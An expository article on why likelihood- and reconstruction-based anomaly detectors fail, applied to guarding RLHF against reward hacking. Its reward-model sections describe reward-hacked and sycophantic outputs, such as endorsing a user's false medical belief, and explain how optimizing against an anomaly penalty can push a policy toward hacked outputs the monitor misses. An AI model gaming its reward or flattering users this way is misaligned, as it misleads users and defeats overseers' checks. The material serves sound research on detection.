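# When reconstruction error fails to flag degenerate or reward-hacked outputs

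## Likelihood, reconstruction error and learned rewards

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that deviate from what is normal. A common method is to train a generative model on normal data and flag inputs to which the model assigns low likelihood. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that an image model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigns a higher likelihood to a blank grey image than to the photographs.

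A related method uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, and flags the inputs they rebuild poorly. Researchers have since applied both kinds of score to language model training, to guard against models that exploit errors in a learned reward. The scored inputs then come from a search for high reward, rather than being drawn at random from an unusual source.

### Density, likelihood and bits per dimension

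A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can draw new samples from it. For images and other continuous data, the model computes a density p(x), a function that is never negative and integrates to one over all possible inputs. A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, so a single point can have a very high density while the region around it holds almost no probability. For text, which consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes probabilities directly. An autoregressive model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it and multiplies these probabilities together.

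"Likelihood" covers both cases, the density for images and the probability for text. Because the raw values are extremely large or small, researchers work with the logarithm, log p(x), and training maximizes its average over the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives why this amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model:

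D_KL(p_data ‖ p) = E[log p_data(x) − log p(x)]

Because the average E is taken over real data, the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data occur, so training pushes the model to cover all the data. Density in regions without data is penalized only indirectly, because total probability must equal one and less is left for the regions with data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates this by fitting a single round Gaussian, which is too simple a model, to data with several clusters. The fit that maximizes likelihood spreads a lot of probability over the empty space.

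For images the usual unit is bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number D of input values:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower value means a more likely image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has D = 3,072, since each pixel has three colour values. The unit comes from data compression. Theis and colleagues show that adding uniform noise to the whole-number pixel values before training makes the average negative log-likelihood an upper bound on the number of bits that a lossless code built from the model would need. A code built from a model that averages 4 bits per dimension could therefore store ordinary 8-bit images in half the space or less. Small differences in this unit correspond to very large differences in density. If two 32 by 32 colour images differ by one bit per dimension, their densities differ by a factor of 2 to the power 3,072.

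A model's likelihood is also a weak indicator of the quality of its samples. Theis and colleagues mix a good model with a bad one so that 99 in 100 samples are noise. The log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while differences between models on 32-by-32 images can run into thousands of nats.

### Autoencoders and their relatives

An autoencoder consists of an encoder g, which turns an input x into a code h = g(x), and a decoder f, which turns the code back into an approximation of the input, x̃ = f(h). Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, gives the usual measure of reconstruction error, the squared distance |x − x̃|², which training minimizes on average. A network that simply copied its input would meet this objective with zero error on everything. The common remedy is a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers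 than the input. In Michelucci's example with handwritten digits, 16 numbers are enough to rebuild a 784-pixel image legibly, but with 8 numbers a 4 is reconstructed as a 9.

Anomaly detection by reconstruction assumes that a network with a bottleneck learns to rebuild only the kind of data it trained on. The term "reconstruction error" is also used more broadly, for the error a model makes when it rebuilds a target from an altered version, such as a noisy image or a text with parts removed.

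In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder maps each code to a distribution over inputs. Training maximizes a reconstruction term minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed, simple one. This difference is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps each input to a point in a space with a simple density, usually a Gaussian. The network computes the input's exact log-likelihood by adding the log-density at that point to the logarithm of the factor by which the map scales volume around the input.

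A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the notation of *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025), training mixes an example x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to give x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε. As t grows, x_t contains more noise and less signal. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

### Anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, x is anomalous if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the true density of normal data and τ is a threshold. Because p⁺ is unknown in practice, a detector uses the density of a trained model instead, which can introduce errors.

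An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the training data. Being OOD overlaps with being improbable, but the two are not the same. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog comes from a different source, while a rare breed such as the LaPerm comes from the same source but is improbable. Ruff and colleagues also separate low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet's weave, from semantic ones, such as the dog. A semantic anomaly can be very close to normal data in raw pixels. For example, a dog with cat-like fur may resemble some cats more than those cats resemble each other. An anomaly is also not necessarily bad. One of their examples is a cancer patient who survives far longer than expected.

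### Reward models and what happens when a policy optimizes them

No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so developers learn one from human judgements. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal activations into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimizes

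−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal rewards, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. It constrains the reward only on responses that people compared, so the rewards for all other responses are extrapolations.

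Developers then optimize a model, called the policy, for reward. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses with high scores. Best-of-N is an alternative that takes less compute and doesn't change the policy's parameters. It samples N responses from a reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

How far best-of-N departs from the reference model has a neat answer. Suppose that no two responses tie and that each has a tiny probability. Rank the possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random response has a uniformly distributed rank u. The best of N then has density N·u^(N−1), and the KL divergence from the reference is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which comes to

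log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives about 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512. Many papers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and a loose one when a few responses hold much of the probability. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N also has a built-in ceiling, since it cannot make any response more than N times as probable as it was and can never return one that the reference model would not produce.

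Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy π away from a reference model π_ref. The policy maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert treats this as one case of a general form, reward minus λ times some regularizer, and reports that it is still the most popular choice in 2026. Its purpose, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to keep the policy close to the training distribution.

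Beirami and colleagues quote a closed form for the optimum, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/λ). At λ = 0.1, a reward one unit higher than another response's multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000, so a modest error in the reward can outweigh a large difference in probability under the reference model. For a single response, the penalty is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The second term is the likelihood score used in anomaly detection, with the reference model as the model of normality.

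Reward hacking is earning a high learned reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say it occurs when optimization shifts probability towards outputs with a higher learned reward but a lower true reward. Typically both rewards rise at first, and then the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this decline from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward stops tracking what people want.

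### Three places to put an anomaly score

Suppose a score s(y) is high for abnormal responses. A developer can use it as a filter after generation, discarding every response with s(y) above a threshold. Because the filter's results aren't used to train the policy, they don't push it toward bad responses that have normal scores. This protection weakens if the developer then picks the highest-reward response among those that pass, or trains the next policy on the responses that pass.

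A score can instead serve as a term in the reward model's training loss, which becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ·s. The term no longer applies once the reward model is trained, so it does not penalize a policy that later produces strange responses. It can help only by leaving the reward model with fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

When the score s(y) is used as a penalty, the policy is trained to maximize r(y) − λ·s(y), which favours responses with a high reward and a low score. If some bad responses have both, optimization moves the policy towards them, and the score's failure to flag them matters far more than it would under random sampling.

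*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a system with components at three stages. During reward-model training, an extra term limits how much information about the response a compressed representation retains. During policy training, a penalty grows with the response's Mahalanobis distance in that representation, which is its distance from the centre of the original model's responses, scaled by their spread in each direction. Once responses are finished, a statistical test flags those whose distance would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Evidence that the test works doesn't show that the penalty works, because only the penalty creates training pressure on the policy to evade the distance measurement.

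### Anomalous, degenerate and reward-hacked outputs

A correct answer to a tax question, written in rhyming couplets, is anomalous because almost no normal answers look like it. It is still informative, and if the reward model gives it a mediocre score, it is not reward-hacked.

A degenerate output has collapsed into something trivial, such as an empty reply. If a company's support staff often closed tickets without writing anything, an empty reply is likely under a model of those records, but a reward model that penalizes unhelpfulness will score it low.

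A fluent, well-organized answer that endorses a user's false belief about a medicine is reward-hacked if it earns a high reward because the people who compared responses tended to prefer agreement. Such an answer has plenty of content and reads like an ordinary one. Lambert describes a real failure of this type, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

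Each of these examples has one of the properties and lacks the other two, so none of the properties implies another. But a single output can have all three. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gives such text a high score. That output is anomalous, degenerate and hacked, and an anomaly score has a good chance of catching it. The agreeable medical answer is harder to catch and probably more typical, since Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of surface traits, such as length and agreement, the most common form of reward hacking.

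The same survey also gives a reason for optimism about detection, since strong optimization tends to push a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. Miao and colleagues report that hacked responses are outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation. But that representation is learned from human preferences, and a likelihood computed on the text itself may be ordinary for the same responses.

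## Why an anomaly can have a higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The trained model assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street-level pictures, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Constant grey images were the extreme case, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Random pixel noise scored 15.8, so the model does flag some abnormal inputs.

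Other pairs of data sets show the same effect. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A VAE and a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, reproduced both results. But the effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than the house numbers, as an anomaly detector should. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training earlier would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout.

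The flow's log-likelihood has two terms. The log-density at the mapped point was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be, but the volume term reversed that order. To test whether the volume term was the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor for every image, but the house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

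### Similar mean, smaller variance

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse by hand. Let p* be the distribution of the training photographs, q that of the house numbers, and x₀ their mean, on the assumption that both have the same one. Nalisnick and colleagues replace log p(x) with its second-order Taylor expansion around x₀, average it over each distribution and subtract. The constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

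E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log-density at the mean, the Σs are covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, the distribution concentrated closer to the mean has a higher average likelihood, because the log-density falls less there.

In the constant-volume Glow, the curvature is negative for any setting of the weights. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, against 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The approximate difference in log-likelihood is then

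(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where the αs depend on the weights and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian to which the flow maps. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours the house numbers no matter how training turns out. It also implies that moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this for both data sets.

They rightly call the approximation "crude". A Taylor expansion is accurate only near x₀, and most photographs are far from uniform grey. The two means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 grey levels out of 256. The derivation also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores the strong resemblance between neighbouring pixels. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the expansion amounts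 to approximating the model by a single Gaussian.

### High density, little probability

A Gaussian does show how a point can be both the most likely and almost impossible to draw. Take D = 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − |x|²/2

At the centre, |x|² is zero. For a random sample, it is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is near 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. The log-likelihood at the centre is therefore about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

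Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. They lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from it. A ball of half that radius has 2^3,072 (about e^2,129) times less volume than the full ball. The density at the centre is only e^1,536 times higher than at the full radius, so the smaller ball holds almost none of the probability.

The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) takes its formal definition from information theory. A sequence of N samples is typical if its average log-density is within a small ε of −H(p), where the entropy H(p) is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of a single sample has a standard deviation of 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. The centre is the densest point, but its log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension above the average,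 so it is far outside the typical set.

Several researchers have proposed that SVHN has a high likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model for the same reason, which would explain why such a model never generates house numbers. However, the measured differences in likelihood are too large for a Gaussian. In any Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood to D-dimensional data, the log-likelihood at the centre exceeds the training average by exactly D/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, whatever the covariance. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers exceeded the CIFAR-10 test images by 1.07 bits per dimension, and grey images exceeded them by 2.87. Glow's density must therefore have much sharper peaks than a Gaussian's, and the typical-set account does not explain where those peaks come from. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) also notes that, in practice,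 abnormal data would count as typical if their likelihoods happened to match those of the training data.

### Complexity, entropy and intrinsic dimension

The images with the highest likelihoods tend to be simple. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored twelve sets of images with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Plain colours scored highest, followed by handwritten characters on an empty background, while traffic signs and random noise scored lowest. They measured complexity as the size of each image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. They concluded that file size alone would detect anomalies about as well as the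 models did.

Some correlation is expected, since a likelihood is itself a code length. Its strength is surprising because it means a model trained only on animals and vehicles ranks images much as a general-purpose compressor does. In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at every step. But averaging k × k independent pixels also divides their variance by k², so the variance argument predicts the same rise.

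A more recent experiment separates the effect of variance from that of compressibility. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random normal image has a higher likelihood than a random abnormal one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the order is almost completely inverted. Without noise, the AUROC was very low. It rose quickly to about 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above roughly 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise of that size adds 0.0001 to each pixel's variance, less than 2% of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in any colour channel. If variance explained the inverted order, the AUROC should therefore have barely changed. The noise does, however,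 destroy the smoothness that makes the images compressible.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the role of simplicity through entropy. For data from any distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ splits into two terms:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −D_KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The first term measures how badly the model fits Q, as a detector needs. The second depends on Q alone and is higher for simple data. If P_θ fits the normal distribution P perfectly, abnormal data still have the higher average likelihood whenever

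H(P) − H(Q) > D_KL(Q ‖ P)

Suppose that P is a standard Gaussian and Q is a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. The entropy difference is 0.69 nats per dimension and KL(Q‖P) is 0.32, so the average log-density under P is 0.375 nats per dimension higher for points from Q than for points from P. Even with P known exactly, so that there is no estimation error, a random point from Q has a higher density under P than a random point from P about 70% of the time in one dimension. This rises to 80% in two dimensions and almost 100% in 3,072, because the average gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions D, while the random variation grows only with √D.

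The decomposition is an identity, so no experiment can contradict it, but the claim that the entropy term explains the image results needs evidence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The noise experiment supports their account but doesn't isolate the entropy term. Noisy images of house numbers have higher entropy, but they may also fit the model worse, which would lower their likelihood through the first term.

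Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, replace entropy with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be an image of its kind. They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One, shaped like a flat disc, holds nearly all the probability and has standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other, shaped like a needle, holds a small share δ and has standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is about ten times higher, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

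This also explains the one-way pattern. A model can put a very high density on a thin region while giving it almost no total probability. If the abnormal data were more complex than the training data, a high density over them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the trained models and found that, under a Fashion-MNIST model, the digits have higher likelihoods and lower intrinsic dimensions than the clothing. They built a detector that uses this combination. However, their estimator for diffusion models gives very different values from established estimators on image data, so only the ranking of its estimates is informative.

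### Generic features and misestimation

Geometry alone doesn't explain why a model's density spikes fall on images of house numbers, because the spikes could be almost anywhere that has little volume. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) offer an explanation for flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of transforming images that aren't specific to the training set. Many flows, including Glow, consist of coupling layers, which use one part of the image to compute how to shift and scale the rest. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes how these layers predict hidden pixels from local correlations and adapt to information passed on by earlier layers. Both methods work on any smooth image, whatever it shows.

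Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the coupling layers to favour the content of the images, and detection improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment covered only flows. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that other models have a similar bias, but concede that nobody has conclusively explained why diffusion models show the same inversion.

All these accounts can hold even if the model is nearly right. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to the model instead. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Zhang et al. reject the typical-set account because it allows abnormal data to fall where normal data can also occur. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of animals and vehicles, and collecting more of them would never produce a cropped house number. If the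 two kinds of image never overlap, the true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number is zero, so a perfect model would give it a log-likelihood of minus infinity, and any finite value is an estimation error.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that the assumption of no overlap is fragile, because even the slightest Gaussian noise on the data makes every image possible and removes the infinity. But with so little noise, the true density of a house-number image would still be extremely low, so a model that assigns house numbers a higher density than photographs would be wrong.

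Kamkari and colleagues agree that the two sets don't overlap but dispute that poor fit is the cause. They found that the models' own samples often have lower likelihoods than abnormal images, which they consider inconsistent with poor fit. However, samples from a perfect model would have the same range of likelihoods as new photographs, so the stark difference they report between the two is itself a sign of poor fit.

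Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good fit. Suppose a model diverts a fraction δ of its probability from photographs to a thin region around images of house numbers. Its average log-likelihood on photographs falls by −log(1 − δ), which is 0.001 nats for δ = 0.001. The average negative log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is around 7,400 nats, so maximum-likelihood training barely penalizes this error, even though it completely changes the ranking of abnormal images. Zhang and colleagues are right that this is misestimation if the two kinds of image don't overlap, but improving the model's score on the training objective may not remove it.

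Kamoi and Kobayashi show one way a model's design produces such errors. They trained a small flow on two separate clusters of points in a plane. A flow that starts from a single-peaked Gaussian can't split it in two, so some density remains between the clusters. Points in this gap had an average log-density of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of the training data. With a two-peaked starting distribution, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

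### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model. An input is only one representation of an object. The same photograph, for example, can be stored in many codes, and two codes hold the same information if the conversion between them is invertible. Whether the photograph is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the code. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should classify an object the same way after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

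Density doesn't meet this requirement. If z = f(x), then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space and so lowers the density. For instance, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A point at 0.9 then has density 1.8 and a point at 0.1 has density 0.2, so a detector would flag the second. In the coordinate z = x², the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and no point stands out. In the coordinate z = x³, it is 2x/3x² = 2/(3x), which gives 0.74 for the first point and 6.7 for the second. The detector would now flag the first, although nothing about the points or their probabilities has changed.

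Le Lan and Dinh prove that if a density is positive everywhere on a convex region, a change of coordinates can always give anomalies a higher likelihood than normal data. One such change makes the density uniform, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can separate the two. For any continuous score with a positive lower bound, another change makes the density equal to that score by altering only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a rotation that acts only in a small area around a normal and an abnormal point can swap them, exchanging their densities without changing the overall distribution. Therefore, even if the data follow a standard Gaussian in a learned representation, the outliers in that representation may not be the real anomalies.

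Density can also fail to identify anomalies in ordinary coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the rest are shades of black. The blacks cover a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the whites do, so both have a density of about 0.001. A few pixels of one dark grey have a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model therefore flags only the grey pixels, although a viewer would pick out the white ones.

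The flow from 2018 is another example, since it maps images to its internal space by an invertible change of coordinates. House numbers were slightly less likely than photographs in that space, but much more likely in pixel space. This doesn't make the internal space the correct one, because in the constant-volume Glow, house numbers are more likely than photographs in both spaces.

The argument proves that density alone can't guarantee detection, so every density-based detector relies on an assumption about its coordinates. It does not show that pixel coordinates caused the CIFAR-10 result, or that likelihood fails on most problems. It also assumes positive density everywhere, which Zhang and colleagues reject. The argument doesn't apply to the probability of a region, or to the ratio of two densities at the same point, where the stretching factor cancels. For discrete data such as text,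 an invertible relabelling leaves every probability unchanged, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens can have a similar effect, because it determines which outcomes count as separate.

### Which conditions produce the effect

Outside images, inversion seems to be rare. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a simple flow on 47 tabular data sets, in which each example is a row of measurements. The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of 14 methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one data set, about yeast, where it scored 0.47. Eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5 on that data set.

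None of the 47 cases meets the researchers' definition of the effect. The definition is demanding, since most other detectors must outperform the flow, each by more than a set margin. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is easier to interpret and leads to the same conclusion.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and to correlation between features. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. To test the role of dimension, they reduced images to a limited number of approximately independent components and trained flows on those. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the abnormal data, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With celebrity faces as the normal data, it rose from 0.12 to 0.47. Reducing the dimension weakened the inversion in every case but never removed it, which is consistent with the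 two-Gaussian example, where high dimension amplifies an entropy gap but doesn't create one.

They divided a data set's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features as a proxy for correlation. The ratio is at most 2% for the four image sets they list and between 39% and 81% for the four tables they give as examples. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ratio is still only about 4.5% when a pretrained network converts CIFAR-10 images into 512 learned features, yet flows trained on such features showed no inversion. What the features represent also appears to matter, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings.

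The choice of model also matters, as AUROCs for the same pairs of data sets show:

| Normal data | Abnormal data | Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | Diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues | Flow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.880 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.979 |

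The results in the first two rows are similar across models. For clothing against digits, one flow inverts the order almost completely and the other gets it mostly right. Kim and Yoon used a different type of flow, enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times, so the difference could come from the model or the representation. The digits are the simpler images in both experiments. Simpler abnormal data therefore make an inversion possible, but whether it happens also depends on how the model fits those data in the representation it receives.

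## Why an autoencoder can reconstruct an anomaly well

Reconstruction error is a distance rather than a density, but it fails on many of the same images as density models. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and used its reconstruction error to detect abnormal images. The AUROC was 1.0 for random noise, but 0.175 for house numbers and 0.006 for plain grey images. The last figure means that the autoencoder reconstructed the grey image better than the CIFAR-10 photograph in more than 99% of comparisons.

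Detection by reconstruction needs the error to be low on normal inputs and high on abnormal ones. The training loss averages the squared error over normal data only, so the error on an input that never occurs in those data has no effect on the loss. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the result as an overlap between the region of inputs with an error below the threshold and the region of anomalies, which nothing in the training keeps apart. A likelihood model has a weak safeguard against this because its total probability must equal one, but an autoencoder has no such constraint.

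*Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) describes a mismatch between how autoencoders are trained and what detecting anomalies in medical scans requires. It treats an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion. A useful detector would output the healthy scan, so that the error consisted of the lesion alone. But training rewards a network for reproducing its input, and a network that also reproduces the lesion satisfies that objective equally well.

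### Zero error far from the data

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that the reconstruction error can be exactly zero at any distance from the data. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest relative of an autoencoder. PCA finds the d perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and describes each input by its coordinates along them. Let the columns of the matrix V be these directions, each of length one, and let x be an input, written as a row vector with the data mean subtracted. The coordinates, or code, are xV, and the reconstruction is xVVᵀ. Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, VᵀV is the identity matrix I.

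Now take any point in the retained subspace, a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Its reconstruction is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero. Nothing limits the size of c. The training data occupy a bounded region, so a large enough c puts the point farther from all of them than any distance one cares to name, and the error is still zero.

The proof carries over to linear autoencoders, which have no non-linear units. At the best solution, the encoder multiplies the input by VC, where C is an invertible matrix, and the decoder multiplies the code by C⁻¹Vᵀ. C and C⁻¹ cancel, which leaves VVᵀ as before. Bias terms don't help either, because Bouman and Heskes show that the best biases subtract the mean before encoding and add it back afterwards.

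Suppose that the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and that the code is a single number. The retained direction is the diagonal, and reconstruction replaces both coordinates with their average. The autoencoder reconstructs (100, 100) exactly, with an error of 0. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.7) as (0.6, 0.6), with a mean squared error of (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01. A threshold of 0.005 would therefore flag a point 0.14 away from the nearest normal data and pass one 140 away. If a reward grew along the diagonal, a penalty on this error would not stop a policy from moving far beyond the normal data in that direction.

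Most current networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes show that these networks can also reconstruct anomalies well when the normal data lies on a diagonal. A single ReLU unit can compute the average of the two coordinates plus a bias that keeps the result positive for all normal data, and the decoder can then subtract the bias. The unit stays on at (100, 100) and at every point farther out in that direction, so the network reconstructs these points exactly as the linear one does. In the other direction, the unit eventually switches off and the error grows. With a bias of 1, for example, the network reconstructs (−5, −5) as (−1, −1), with an error of 16.

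### Extrapolation, interpolation and recombination

Larger ReLU networks can extrapolate for a similar reason. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, and the network is then linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on points in a plane. For a single Gaussian cluster, the error in an area well outside the data was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. Data along a curve produced larger areas of this kind, even with a deeper network. However, the encoder and decoder may not match perfectly outside the data, so the error can rise again farther out. The theorem for unlimited distances covers linear autoencoders and special cases such as the diagonal, but not every ReLU network.

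Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented this extrapolation. But when the normal data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder had a band between them where the error was lower than for many normal points. Yoon and colleagues found the same with two clusters and a one-number code. The decoder is continuous, so as the code moves from one cluster's values to the other's, the output traces an unbroken curve across the gap. Inputs near that curve can have a low error even though no normal data occur there. Kamoi and Kobayashi's flow similarly left density between its two clusters.

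An autoencoder trained on images can also reconstruct new combinations of familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as abnormal. The AUROC was 0.902 when the missing digit was 8, but 0.661 for 4, 0.542 for 7, 0.537 for 9 and 0.131 for 1. They suggest that the other digits contain the strokes needed for these shapes. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

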